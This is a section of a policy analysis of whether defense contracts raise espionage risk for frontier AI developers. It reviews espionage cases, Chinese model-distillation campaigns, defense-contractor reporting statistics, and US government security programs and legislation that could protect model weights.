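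Defense contracts could still have mattered. Iranian officers may have had private intelligence about what Amazon hosted, and they would have had good reason to keep it secret. A contract also makes an attack easier to justify publicly, although Iran was willing to threaten companies without one. The war gives little reason to think that canceling OpenAI's Pentagon contract would have removed the danger to its Abu Dhabi campus, and moving the campus out of missile range would have helped much more.

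The lists are even weaker evidence about spying. Iran published threats against buildings to frighten people, but an intelligence service hoping to recruit an Anthropic engineer would gain nothing by announcing it. Anthropic's absence from the lists therefore doesn't show that Iranian hackers were uninterested in the company or cared more about Tesla.

### Signals from China and Russia

Chinese state media reported Iran's threats. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, described the Guard's list as aimed at "the very backbone of America's technology empire," but this coverage doesn't amount to a Chinese threat against the same companies.

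Chinese academics have paid closer attention to AI companies' defense work. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) examines the June presidential memorandum on AI and national security and mentions the Pentagon's classified-network agreements with eight companies. It argues that Washington is drawing the companies that build and host frontier models closer to its national security agencies, and that these companies are losing some freedom to limit how the government uses their products.

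The Fudan article predicts that other major countries will watch the American military's adoption of AI and adjust their own policies, and it recommends crisis communication between governments. It does not call any company a legitimate target. A university commentary is weak evidence of what the Chinese army thinks, but this one shows that Chinese analysts can follow these companies' military ties through public documents.

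In 2022, Russia issued a warning about Western satellites that were helping Ukraine. The same reasoning would apply to servers running a commercial AI model for Ukrainian officers, whether or not the model's developer had a Pentagon contract.

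## Espionage cases at AI companies and statistics from defense contractors

Public evidence of espionage against companies comes from criminal cases, company disclosures, government warnings, and the reports that defense contractors have to file. There is now a fair amount of evidence about AI companies, but most of it concerns attempts to get their technology, which foreign states would want whether or not the companies had Pentagon contracts.

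An espionage case would be evidence that defense work itself makes a company a target if the spy wanted something the company held only because of that work, or chose the company because of it. A theft that began before a company had military customers can't be a result of having them.

### Linwei Ding's thefts from Google

On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had taken over 2,000 pages of confidential documents on the computing systems behind Google's AI, and the Justice Department said he did it to benefit China, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation. An FBI official called Ding's conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges.

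Prosecutors said the copying took place from May 2022 to the spring of 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the systems that join thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. While employed at Google, Ding was involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded.

Under American law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents, even if that government didn't ask for it. The verdict therefore shows whom Ding meant to help, but not that a Chinese intelligence service recruited or directed him.

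When Ding began copying files, Google had long since let its Project Maven contract lapse and still pledged not to build AI for weapons. It won a share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract in December 2022, about seven months after he started, and its Pentagon AI award came more than two years after the thefts ended. The designs he took, for computers that train AI, would have been just as useful to a Chinese competitor if Google had never sold the Pentagon anything.

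### The recording device at OpenAI

The OpenAI case is more recent and much less certain. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and former engineer at the company, hid a recorder in toilet paper and left it behind the TV in an executive meeting room. He pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. In late November a court released him on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked to have the release revoked, and a hearing was set for December 3.

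Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. His lawyer wrote in a court filing that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say they are still investigating what he intended to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer.

Executives might use such a room to discuss new models, fundraising, staff disputes or the Pentagon. A recording could have been useful to a government, a competitor or someone with a personal grievance. Unless prosecutors establish what the recordings were for, the case is not evidence either way on whether defense contracts change who targets an AI developer.

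### Approaches to employees

The case that most obviously involves a military supplier is at Palantir. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that a Russian faces charges of stalking Palantir staff, and lists the case among those that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage.

A stalking charge doesn't establish that a government was behind the stalking. But Palantir is an interesting comparison because it doesn't train frontier models. If a Russian service did target its staff, it would most likely want the software that Palantir supplies to armies and the people who know how it works. Palantir runs Maven and has supplied software to Ukraine during its war with Russia. If a link to Moscow were proven, this would be the best public example of a state pursuing an AI company's employees because of the company's military role.

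An engineer in Google's AI division told the Times that a woman had approached him at a gym in New York earlier in 2026. She said she came from a small town in California, close to his childhood home, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team and later heard that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the Times.

Nothing public indicates which country she might have worked for or what she wanted. The engineer's AI work alone could explain the approach. Google had military business by then, including its Pentagon AI award, but IANS's account does not connect the engineer with it.

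A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected "honey traps," in which a spy uses romance or sex to gain influence over someone, had nearly doubled in a year. Google's military work grew over the same period, but increased reporting could explain some of the rise. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their employees new advice in 2026, such as avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. Employees who have just read such advice will probably report more encounters, including some harmless ones. The near doubling could also mean a rise from 5 incidents to 9 or from 50 to 95, so it doesn't show how common the incidents are.

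Another widely publicized allegation is that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a Chinese spy, an executive at the company Megaspeed. Three House committee chairmen described her as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. Huang told House leaders he did not believe she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry called the allegation unsubstantiated. Even if she were a spy, the case would be weak evidence about defense contracts, because China has an obvious interest in Nvidia's chips whether or not the American military uses them.

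### Distillation by Chinese AI companies

By far the largest documented effort to take something from American frontier developers is one of the least connected with defense. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that six Chinese companies had been distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that the companies extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, over millions of interactions.

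Distilling a closed model means querying it through its developer's public service and training another model on its answers. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), an April White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of using methods such as hiding behind proxy accounts and "jailbreaking" models, which means tricking them into giving answers that their developers try to block.

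The Chinese companies seem to have wanted better products. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points to their interest in reasoning, coding and "agentic" abilities (carrying out long tasks independently). Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* describes the purpose as training the companies' own models. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

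The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026). That is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

The agencies date the campaigns to "at least late 2024," when Anthropic and OpenAI announced their first defense partnerships. The timing is probably a coincidence, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model that September, giving Chinese developers a good commercial reason to study its answers. The classified versions of the two companies' models also run on separate networks, so millions of questions to the public services would not have reached any military data.

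A hostile army could still use a distilled model as a stand-in for the model its enemy uses and practice misleading it, hoping the same tricks would work on the original. But the agencies describe companies trying to catch up with their competitors, and those companies would have had the same reason to copy Claude even if no military had ever used it.

The list of victims doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations. MeriTalk names Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets. Their developers all won Pentagon AI awards in 2025 and sell access to some of the world's strongest closed models. MeriTalk doesn't name Meta's Llama, but a Chinese company can simply download it.

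### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. None is known to have involved a developer's classified work, but the purpose of three is still unclear.

| Case | What the perpetrator wanted | Who was behind it | Did it start before the defense work? | Connection with that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Designs for AI computing systems | An employee who meant to benefit China | Yes, before the AI contracts | None apparent |
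| Recording device at OpenAI | Unknown | Prosecutors have charged one former engineer, who denies it | Probably not | Unknown |
| Stalking of Palantir staff | Unclear | A Russian faces charges, which don't establish a state role | No | Plausible, because military software is central to Palantir's business |
| Approach to a Google engineer | Unknown | Probably a spy, for an unidentified employer | No | None apparent |
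| Distillation | Reasoning, coding and agentic abilities | Six Chinese AI companies | It began at about the same time | None apparent |

Spies may still be interested in the companies' military work. Only a few public cases date from the period when these companies had defense work, and they are not a random sample. Even if a third of all espionage attempts against frontier developers sought military information, three randomly chosen attempts would all lack a military motive about 30% of the time, because (2/3)³ is roughly 0.30.

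The cases are better evidence that an AI developer doesn't need a defense contract to become a target. Ding and the six Chinese companies had enough reason to take American AI technology without such a contract, which supports the argument that frontier developers were already top targets.

### Anthropic before and after its break with the Pentagon

If defense work attracts spies, an AI company that loses that work should eventually attract fewer. Researchers could check this at Anthropic, where the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation was in effect by March 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

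Nothing public suggests that foreign targeting of Anthropic has fallen since then. In the filing for its stock market listing, published in October, the company wrote that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected such attempts to continue. Constantin reports that the filing also warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) includes claims about cyber threats in its summary of the filing's China-related risks. The September advisory named Claude among the models that Chinese companies were distilling.

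None of this evidence measures how targeting changed after the break. A company going public has a legal incentive to disclose anything that might hurt investors, so its filing lists dangers but doesn't necessarily include counts. The filing's phrase "we have been" targeted could refer to applicants from 2024 or from last month. The advisory covers nearly two years and doesn't separate the months before the break from those after it.

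Fake applicants may also be after wages rather than secrets. North Korea has placed information technology workers in foreign companies under false identities, often to earn money for the government. CrowdStrike, a security company, lists this infiltration among the threats to the technology industry in its 2026 report. A worker seeking a salary might apply to Anthropic as well as to a bank or a video game company.

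Anthropic's value to spies has also kept rising for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. Its models have improved quickly, and according to its S-1 filing, they write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly do its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop," or using its AI to build better AI. A rival government would badly want to know how far Anthropic had got. That interest could grow by more than military interest fell, so total targeting could rise even if the contract had attracted spies.

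The break with the Pentagon was also incomplete. Military users kept running Claude for months, the NSA may never have stopped, and employees still remember what they learned. The dispute made the company more famous, and a foreign recruiter who read about it could reasonably have hoped to find Anthropic engineers who were angry at their own government.

If Anthropic lost its facility clearance, it would no longer have a cleared contractor's duty to report suspicious contacts. The government's count of suspicious contacts at the company could then drop to almost nothing, even if foreign services approached its staff as often as before.

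A comparison with OpenAI would be more informative, because OpenAI reached its classified agreement on the same day that Anthropic lost its place. In an invented example, each company records 40 suspicious approaches in the six months before February 27. In the next six months, Anthropic records 60 and OpenAI 80. Judging by Anthropic's figures alone, losing defense work would seem to have done nothing to deter spies, since approaches rose by half. But OpenAI's increase was larger by 20. If the two companies would otherwise have followed the same trend, that difference would reflect the combined effect of Anthropic losing defense work and OpenAI gaining it.

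Even that calculation could mislead, because OpenAI might have released a more impressive model in those months or trained its staff to report more, and either could produce the same difference. It would help to know what the strangers asked about. If they asked OpenAI's staff more often about military users and Anthropic's staff less often, the change would be hard to explain by better models. Neither company has published figures of this kind.

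### What defense contractors report

Much more data exists on cleared contractors in general. They must report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that oversees their security. DCSA judges which reports probably describe foreign attempts to collect information.

In its 2026 report, which covers fiscal 2025, the agency identified roughly 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, according to IANS. It identified them from more than 22,000 suspicious-contact reports. In the previous year's report, it identified more than 2,700 incidents from about 32,000 suspicious-contact reports. These figures cover cleared contractors and universities of every kind, so they are not a count of spying on AI companies.

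Incidents therefore rose by about 7% while reports fell by nearly a third. A fall that large suggests that companies changed what they reported, or that DCSA changed what it counted. The same changes could explain the small rise in incidents.

Officials also count differently. At an event covered by DVIDS, the military's media service, DCSA's director said that 3,000 to 4,000 of more than 32,000 reports were "serious" contacts. Another DCSA official said that 4,000 or 5,000 of 30,000 reports were "credible", according to Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*.

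| Count | Suspicious-contact reports | Those the agency took seriously | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published report, fiscal 2024 | About 32,000 | More than 2,700 | About 8% |
| Published report, fiscal 2025 | More than 22,000 | Roughly 2,900 | About 13% |
| DCSA's director | More than 32,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 | About 9% to 13% |
| Another DCSA official | 30,000 | 4,000 or 5,000 | About 13% to 17% |

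The officials' figures differ from the published ones by much more than the increase of about 200 incidents between the two reports, so that increase is weak evidence that spying on contractors is getting worse.

DCSA oversees more than 10,000 cleared companies, so 2,900 incidents is an average of about 0.3 per company per year. That average is probably misleading for any one company, because a manufacturer of fighter jet parts may face dozens of attempts while a small company that cleans secure offices faces none. A famous AI developer would surely be well above the average.

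### How spies approach cleared companies

In fiscal 2024, the most common method was sending a résumé to a cleared company, which made up 28% of reported attempts, according to DCSA (2026). Another 21% involved seeking out experts, for instance by offering to pay for a consultation, and 16% exploited business relationships such as partnerships and supply arrangements. Email was the most common channel, used in 32% of incidents.

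Entities from East Asia and the Pacific were responsible for 43% of the incidents. The most sought-after technologies included aeronautic systems and software. The agency didn't specify in its release how much of the software was AI.

Fiscal 2024 ended in September 2024, before Anthropic announced its Palantir partnership and OpenAI announced its work with Anduril. The breakdown of methods therefore describes defense contracting just before frontier developers entered it. It can help predict how spies would approach a newly cleared engineer, but it can't show that they have approached one that way.

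Some people are approached because they hold security clearances. In June 2026, American authorities seized the websites of what prosecutors described as fake consulting companies linked to China. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*, reports that the companies used the sites to seek out people with clearances and persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information.

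The sites are better evidence for a contract effect than the 2,900 incidents, because the people behind them wanted access to secrets. An AI engineer who gets a clearance to install ChatGPT at a military command joins the group they were targeting. A colleague without a clearance who works on the next public version of ChatGPT may be just as attractive to a foreign service, but for a different reason.

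### What hackers look for at defense suppliers

Reports from security companies suggest that some states choose hacking targets for their role in a war. In a February 2026 report, Google said that hackers linked to Russia were trying to break into defense contractors, especially organizations involved with drones. According to California Insider's *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies*, Google found that these groups concentrated on companies supporting technologies used in the war in Ukraine.

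Russia's interest here depends more on what is used on the battlefield than on frontier AI research. If the same groups chose AI developers in the same way, they would care about OpenAI's work with Anduril on drone defenses, and perhaps about a model that turns spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm, but they might care little about which developer has the best mathematics model. A defense contract could then attract an attacker that previously had little interest in the developer.

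The comparison has limits. A drone manufacturer's main product is a weapon that Russian soldiers may have to shoot down. OpenAI makes most of its money outside defense, and its military products are mostly adaptations of a general model. A hacker who wants to know how a particular drone works would do better to break into the company that builds it than into OpenAI.

Google also described hackers imitating defense companies' products to break into military organizations. An officer who uses ChatGPT for classified work might open a message that appears to be about a ChatGPT update, but would probably be suspicious of one from a company the military doesn't use. A defense contract can therefore make a developer's name useful to an attacker who never breaks into the developer's computers. The military would suffer most of the damage, but the developer could lose its customers' trust.

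In November, Google reported that hackers had used an AI tool in an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Chinese and North Korean hackers were also using AI platforms to analyze stolen information and impersonate recruiters, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These uses of AI make it easier to spy on all kinds of companies. Impersonating recruiters is already a good way to reach engineers, and a convincing conversation in fluent English no longer requires a trained officer for each target.

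Other findings support the view that spies want AI technology for its own sake. CrowdStrike found that several Chinese hacking groups targeted the technology sector more than any other industry, and said the targeting had escalated because they wanted to steal AI capabilities and intellectual property they couldn't build quickly enough. Most technology companies have no military contracts. CrowdStrike sells protection against these groups, which gives it a reason to emphasize the danger, but its explanation fits both the distillation campaigns and Ding's thefts.

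"Technology sector" is a broad category, though. It can include companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which hold large military contracts, and an intruder may break into a software supplier only to reach its customers. A count by industry can't distinguish those attacks from attempts to steal AI research.

### Why the numbers exaggerate some risks and miss others

Because cleared companies must report suspicious approaches, they look more heavily targeted relative to other companies than they really are. Suppose two AI developers each receive 100 suspicious approaches a year. The cleared one trains its staff, has a duty to report, and reports 60 of them to the government. The uncleared one mentions 10 to the FBI. The cleared developer would appear to face six times as much spying, even though both received the same number of approaches.

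The numbers could also miss a real effect. A cleared developer might receive more approaches than an uncleared one but report the same number, because its staff are poorly trained while the uncleared developer spends heavily on security and voluntarily reports everything. DCSA has trouble detecting patterns even in the reports it gets. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that DCSA's computer system lacked analytic tools that would make it easier to identify risks and regional trends.

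Incident counts overrepresent clumsy espionage attempts, because skilled ones are less likely to seem suspicious and be reported. An engineer will report a stranger at the gym who seems "off" but has no reason to report a friendly former colleague who asks good questions. The number of reports may therefore fall when a foreign service gets better at spying.

Criminal cases are a biased sample of espionage. Prosecutors need a defendant they can arrest, which favors cases against employees in California over cases against hackers in Beijing. They also need evidence they can show in court. If someone stole classified information about how a military command used Claude, officials might prefer to keep the theft secret, since a trial could reveal more about the system or expose what officials knew to the foreign service. So the public record is probably missing some of the cases that would connect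 spying with defense work.

Given that possibility, the absence of such cases from the public record should only slightly lower estimates of the contract effect, though the possibility isn't evidence that such cases exist.

### How much the contract seems to add

The best-supported finding is that frontier developers attract foreign theft even without military customers. Ding began stealing from Google before the company's AI contracts, and the Chinese companies distilled public products for commercial use, so ending a Pentagon contract would not have stopped either.

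Spies have sought out people who hold security clearances, which is reasonable evidence that a clearance brings additional approaches. Russia's attention to drone suppliers suggests that companies whose products matter in a current war are also targeted more. Both findings come from outside the frontier AI developers, so applying them to OpenAI or Google assumes that foreign intelligence services treat an AI engineer at a military command much as they treat other contractors. That seems likely, since the engineer would hold similar information.

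The size of the effect is much harder to judge. Defense work has probably added slightly to the already very heavy interest in a company like OpenAI as a whole, but it may be the main reason a foreign service would choose one of the relatively few employees who know how the military uses the company's models over a colleague. A company that tracked only its total number of suspicious contacts could easily miss this change. It would have a better chance of noticing if it kept a separate record of how often strangers approached its cleared staff and what they asked.

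## The protection that governments offer AI developers

A defense contract seems to add danger mainly around the employees and data involved in military work. The US government has several programs that could make a developer safer, but they protect different things, and many are unrelated to contracts. Only the programs that depend on a contract can offset the danger the contract adds. Some programs are voluntary, while others impose requirements that can still protect a company by making it spend on security it would otherwise have skipped.

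### What the White House offers willing companies

President Trump made the broadest offer on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure America's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint exercises to find weaknesses in AI systems, help vet employees, and support security research that companies can't do alone. They may also improve data center security and give companies the kind of technical support that defense suppliers receive.

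Help with vetting could be especially useful against insiders like Linwei Ding. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but only the government is likely to know that a former employer was a front for a foreign intelligence service.

A company does not need a defense contract to take part. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), also describes the partnerships as an offer to willing companies. But the offer is weak. The agencies "may" provide each kind of help, so they could share threat intelligence with a company and never help it vet anyone. The memorandum gives companies no right they could enforce in court, and the work depends on funding from Congress. The 120 days ended on October 3, and it is unclear which developers, if any, have formed a partnership.

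The memorandum's plan for high-security computing is of limited use to developers. Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to draw up a plan that should include high-security facilities for advanced AI computing. The facilities are meant to give military and intelligence agencies enough computing power, and the memorandum does not offer them to companies for training commercial models. OpenAI might someday train a military version of ChatGPT in such a facility, which would help protect that version, but the weights of the ordinary version would still be on servers that OpenAI owns or rents.

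The memorandum also creates duties for contractors. Agencies must ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This could make sabotage harder. If someone broke into OpenAI and tried to send a corrupted update to the classified system, a government reviewer who recognized the problem could stop it.

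Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year for certain reasons, including sharing threat intelligence. A company in Anthropic's position could therefore lose its military business but keep an agreement to exchange warnings. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, expects agencies to turn the memorandum's general policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

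Trump's memorandum replaced one that President Biden signed in October 2024, which also offered developers protection without requiring a defense contract. Biden made it government policy to protect AI companies and universities from foreign spies and to assist them when necessary, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024). Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) reported that he also told agencies to give developers timely information about cybersecurity and counterintelligence.

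Biden gave officials 90 days to review whether intelligence agencies gave enough priority to foreign spying on American AI, and 180 days to list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. Those deadlines fell on January 22 and April 22, 2025, after he left office. Trump's version is more specific about the help a company might receive. But its public instructions on collecting intelligence concern foreign AI technology, and they don't include an equivalent of Biden's instruction to watch the spies who target American developers. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may cover those spies.

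### Early government access to powerful models

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which mostly concerns the danger of people using AI to hack networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers can voluntarily let the government examine a powerful new model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials had until August 1 to define which models the review covers, using a classified test of how well a model can hack. A developer's military contracts don't affect whether its model qualifies.

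Trump also ordered a Treasury-led clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, due by July 2. A developer might learn from it about a flaw in software it uses. The order came with no new money, and the Treasury's 2027 budget request had included none specifically for the clearinghouse.

The voluntary review has drawbacks as well as benefits for a developer worried about spies. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to work more closely with defense and civilian agencies on security, but also to face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data. It warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. A developer with no Pentagon contract could then have some of its secrets held in government offices, which is one of the risks that contractors face. A contract adds less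 to this risk as more developers take part in the reviews.

### What Congress required in the 2026 defense act

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year to set military policy. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, has three sections that could affect how well developers protect their models.

Section 1512 required the Pentagon to set a department-wide policy for its own security, protecting AI systems and the models used in national defense against threats such as tampering, data leaks and model theft, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy was due within 180 days, by June 16, 2026, and a report to Congress on existing practices was due by August 31. A good policy would make a military copy of ChatGPT safer, but the section places no direct duty on OpenAI.

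Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. According to Lawfare, the standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts. The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest hackers most. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks.

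Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules and asked only for a progress update by June 16, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's main cybersecurity program for contractors began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and was not final until the autumn of 2025. Congress passed that act in December 2019, so the rules took nearly six years. At the same pace, the AI rules would arrive in late 2031, and developers would have trained many generations of models by then.

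The Pentagon may also choose weak rules. Section 1513 directs it to weigh the rules' security benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this with a January memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins." They conclude that Congress may have to be persistent to get a rigorous assessment.

Section 6601, the one most directly about theft, requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). The guidance must identify which parts of a developer's work would most help a rival state that gained access to them. The NSA may collaborate with companies that volunteer, provide computing resources, and share the results with private companies whether or not they have contracts. Congress again set no deadline,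 and it let the NSA publish the guidance in classified form, which a company without cleared staff could not normally read.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the June and August deadlines. It owed the June update and the August report to congressional committees, so it could have delivered both without telling the public. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the Pentagon had set up another group the act required, a committee on advanced AI that was due by April 1.

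The fiscal 2027 act may add little protection. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues found in the drafts cover topics such as autonomous weapons, AI agents and competition among suppliers. A House Armed Services Committee document lists a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities involving the Pentagon's AI, which could help a developer if military users found a flaw in its model and told the company. None of these provisions would require a developer to guard its own training systems better.

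### The contractor cybersecurity certification

Section 1513 builds on an existing program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defense contractors protect certain kinds of sensitive but unclassified government information. A contractor that handles the more sensitive kind generally has to meet 110 security requirements, such as limiting who can log in and keeping records of what users do. Contractors must also report to the Pentagon within 72 hours any hack that affects such information.

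The certification covers the computers that hold the government's information and the systems that protect or connect to them. A company can therefore put its Pentagon files on a separate network and have assessors examine only that network. Many suppliers do this, and it is a sensible way to keep costs down. But a developer could pass the assessment without changing its training cluster.

Even the separate network may not be covered by the usual rules, because the Pentagon's procurement regulation doesn't automatically apply to "other transaction agreements" such as OpenAI's. Officials can write equivalent requirements into such an agreement but don't have to. The same problem could weaken section 1513. Congress seems to have meant the section to cover these agreements, since its definition includes any "contract or other agreement", but changing the procurement regulation would not be enough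 to bind the companies that have them.

### Clearances for companies and people

Before a company can get a facility clearance, a government agency or a contractor that already has one must sponsor it, normally because the company needs classified information for a contract. The government then examines the company's owners and leaders, including any foreign influence over them. Once cleared, the company must appoint people responsible for security, train its staff, and run a program to detect insiders who might steal or leak secrets.

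Employees who need access to classified information go through a background investigation and then continuing checks, and they must report many of their foreign contacts and trips. This should make it harder for a spy to recruit an OpenAI engineer working at a military command, because someone is likely to ask about a consultant the engineer met in Singapore.

But the government clears people who need its secrets, and they are often not the people who can copy the weights. A hypothetical developer has 5,000 employees, of whom 100 have clearances and 200 can access the weights of its best model. If clearances were unrelated to weight access, about 4 of those 200 people would have one, and the other 196 would have gone through only whatever checks the company runs. In practice the overlap might be larger, since the engineers who install a model at a military site may also work with its weights.

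Companies get security clearances for their employees mostly, but not entirely, through government contracts. The Department of Homeland Security has long sponsored clearances for some employees of companies that run critical infrastructure. Agencies also sometimes let a person without a clearance briefly see a particular secret when there is an urgent reason.

### Cyber services for defense suppliers

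The NSA offers free security services to Pentagon contractors and subcontractors. It can block connections to websites that hackers are known to use, scan a company's internet-facing systems for weaknesses, and share unpublished threat intelligence. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center runs a separate program in which defense suppliers exchange information about attacks and get help analyzing malicious software.

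These services can protect a company's whole network, including parts unrelated to the military, so they can cover more of the network than CMMC does. They are also the clearest example of help that a company gets because it is a supplier.

The services are most useful to small manufacturers that can't afford good security teams, and may add less for a frontier developer. Google has its own analysts tracking Russian and Chinese hackers, and probably wouldn't learn much from a scan of its public websites. It could learn more from the NSA's unpublished intelligence, because it can't intercept a foreign government's communications itself.

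The June memorandum may also have ended the contractors' advantage, because it lets agencies give willing AI companies support similar to what defense suppliers get. If the NSA gives Anthropic the same services as OpenAI even after Anthropic has lost its Pentagon work, those services are not a benefit of OpenAI keeping its Pentagon work.

### Prosecution

On November 5, 2026, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after Trump told agencies in a September order to call AI "super intelligence." Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that the task force will pursue foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or companies that use AI for fraud. It will also take over the unit that challenges state AI laws in court, and serve as the department's main link to a White House group led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.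 The department didn't disclose the task force's budget or staff size.

*DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) reports that one of the task force's aims is to keep AI from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad." That could include tampering with a developer's models, but most of what the department has announced concerns crimes that people commit with AI. Executive Order 14409 has a similar emphasis. It tells prosecutors to prioritize laws against identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, but does not list economic espionage, the crime for which a jury convicted Ding.

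Prosecutors can still bring espionage cases whether or not the victim has a military contract. The Justice Department's guidance to companies in early December tells them to have rigorous internal controls so that their AI works as planned (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*), but it doesn't offer them protection.

### How a warning reaches a security team

Clearances could help most when the government learns of an attack before the developer does. Suppose the NSA has secretly gained access to a server used by Chinese hackers. It finds that they have a working attack on the software that manages a developer's training cluster. At a company without cleared staff, the warning might travel like this:

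1. The NSA classifies its report, because the details would reveal that it has access to the server.
2. Analysts work out which company is in danger, and officials decide to warn it.
3. Officials write an unclassified version that leaves out how they know. The office that collected the intelligence has to approve the wording, which may take hours or weeks.
4. The NSA or the FBI sends the company a short message, perhaps telling it to update the software and block certain internet addresses.
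5. The security team decides how urgent the message is without knowing who is planning the attack or what they want. If it gets dozens of similar messages a month, it may put this one at the end of the list.

If the company's head of security has a clearance, officials don't have to wait for approved wording. They can explain in a secure room which country is behind the attack, what it is after and how soon it might act. The head of security can ask questions and may know something the NSA doesn't, such as that the company replaced the vulnerable program last month.

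A head of security who has been given classified details of a threat can't repeat them to engineers without clearances, type them into the company's ordinary systems, or use them to explain to the chief executive why training has to stop for a day. The head of security might be able to order an urgent software update, but officials may want to approve even that, since a sudden fix could reveal to the hackers that someone is watching them. The engineers will still need unclassified instructions eventually, so the main benefit of a cleared head of security is that the company learns of the threat sooner and takes the warning more seriously.

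This works only if someone responsible for protecting the model weights has the clearance. An engineer who helps officers use ChatGPT at a military command may have no authority over the training cluster and may not know who does. A developer could therefore have 100 cleared employees and still get little warning of an attack on its weights.

The government also needs information from companies. A 2015 law set up a voluntary system for companies to share signs of cyberattacks with federal agencies, and it protected them from some lawsuits over what they shared. The law expired on January 30, 2026, and as of April Congress was considering whether to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Without such protection, a company's lawyers may advise it not to share. Contractors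 still have to report attacks on Pentagon data, so the government should keep hearing about those.

### Do the duties reach the weights?

The security requirements now in force mostly protect the Pentagon's own systems and information. CMMC covers unclassified government data. The rules for cleared companies cover classified information, and the weights of a commercial model aren't classified. These rules therefore don't protect the original model on the developer's servers, although a copy on a classified network gets strong protection because of where it is.

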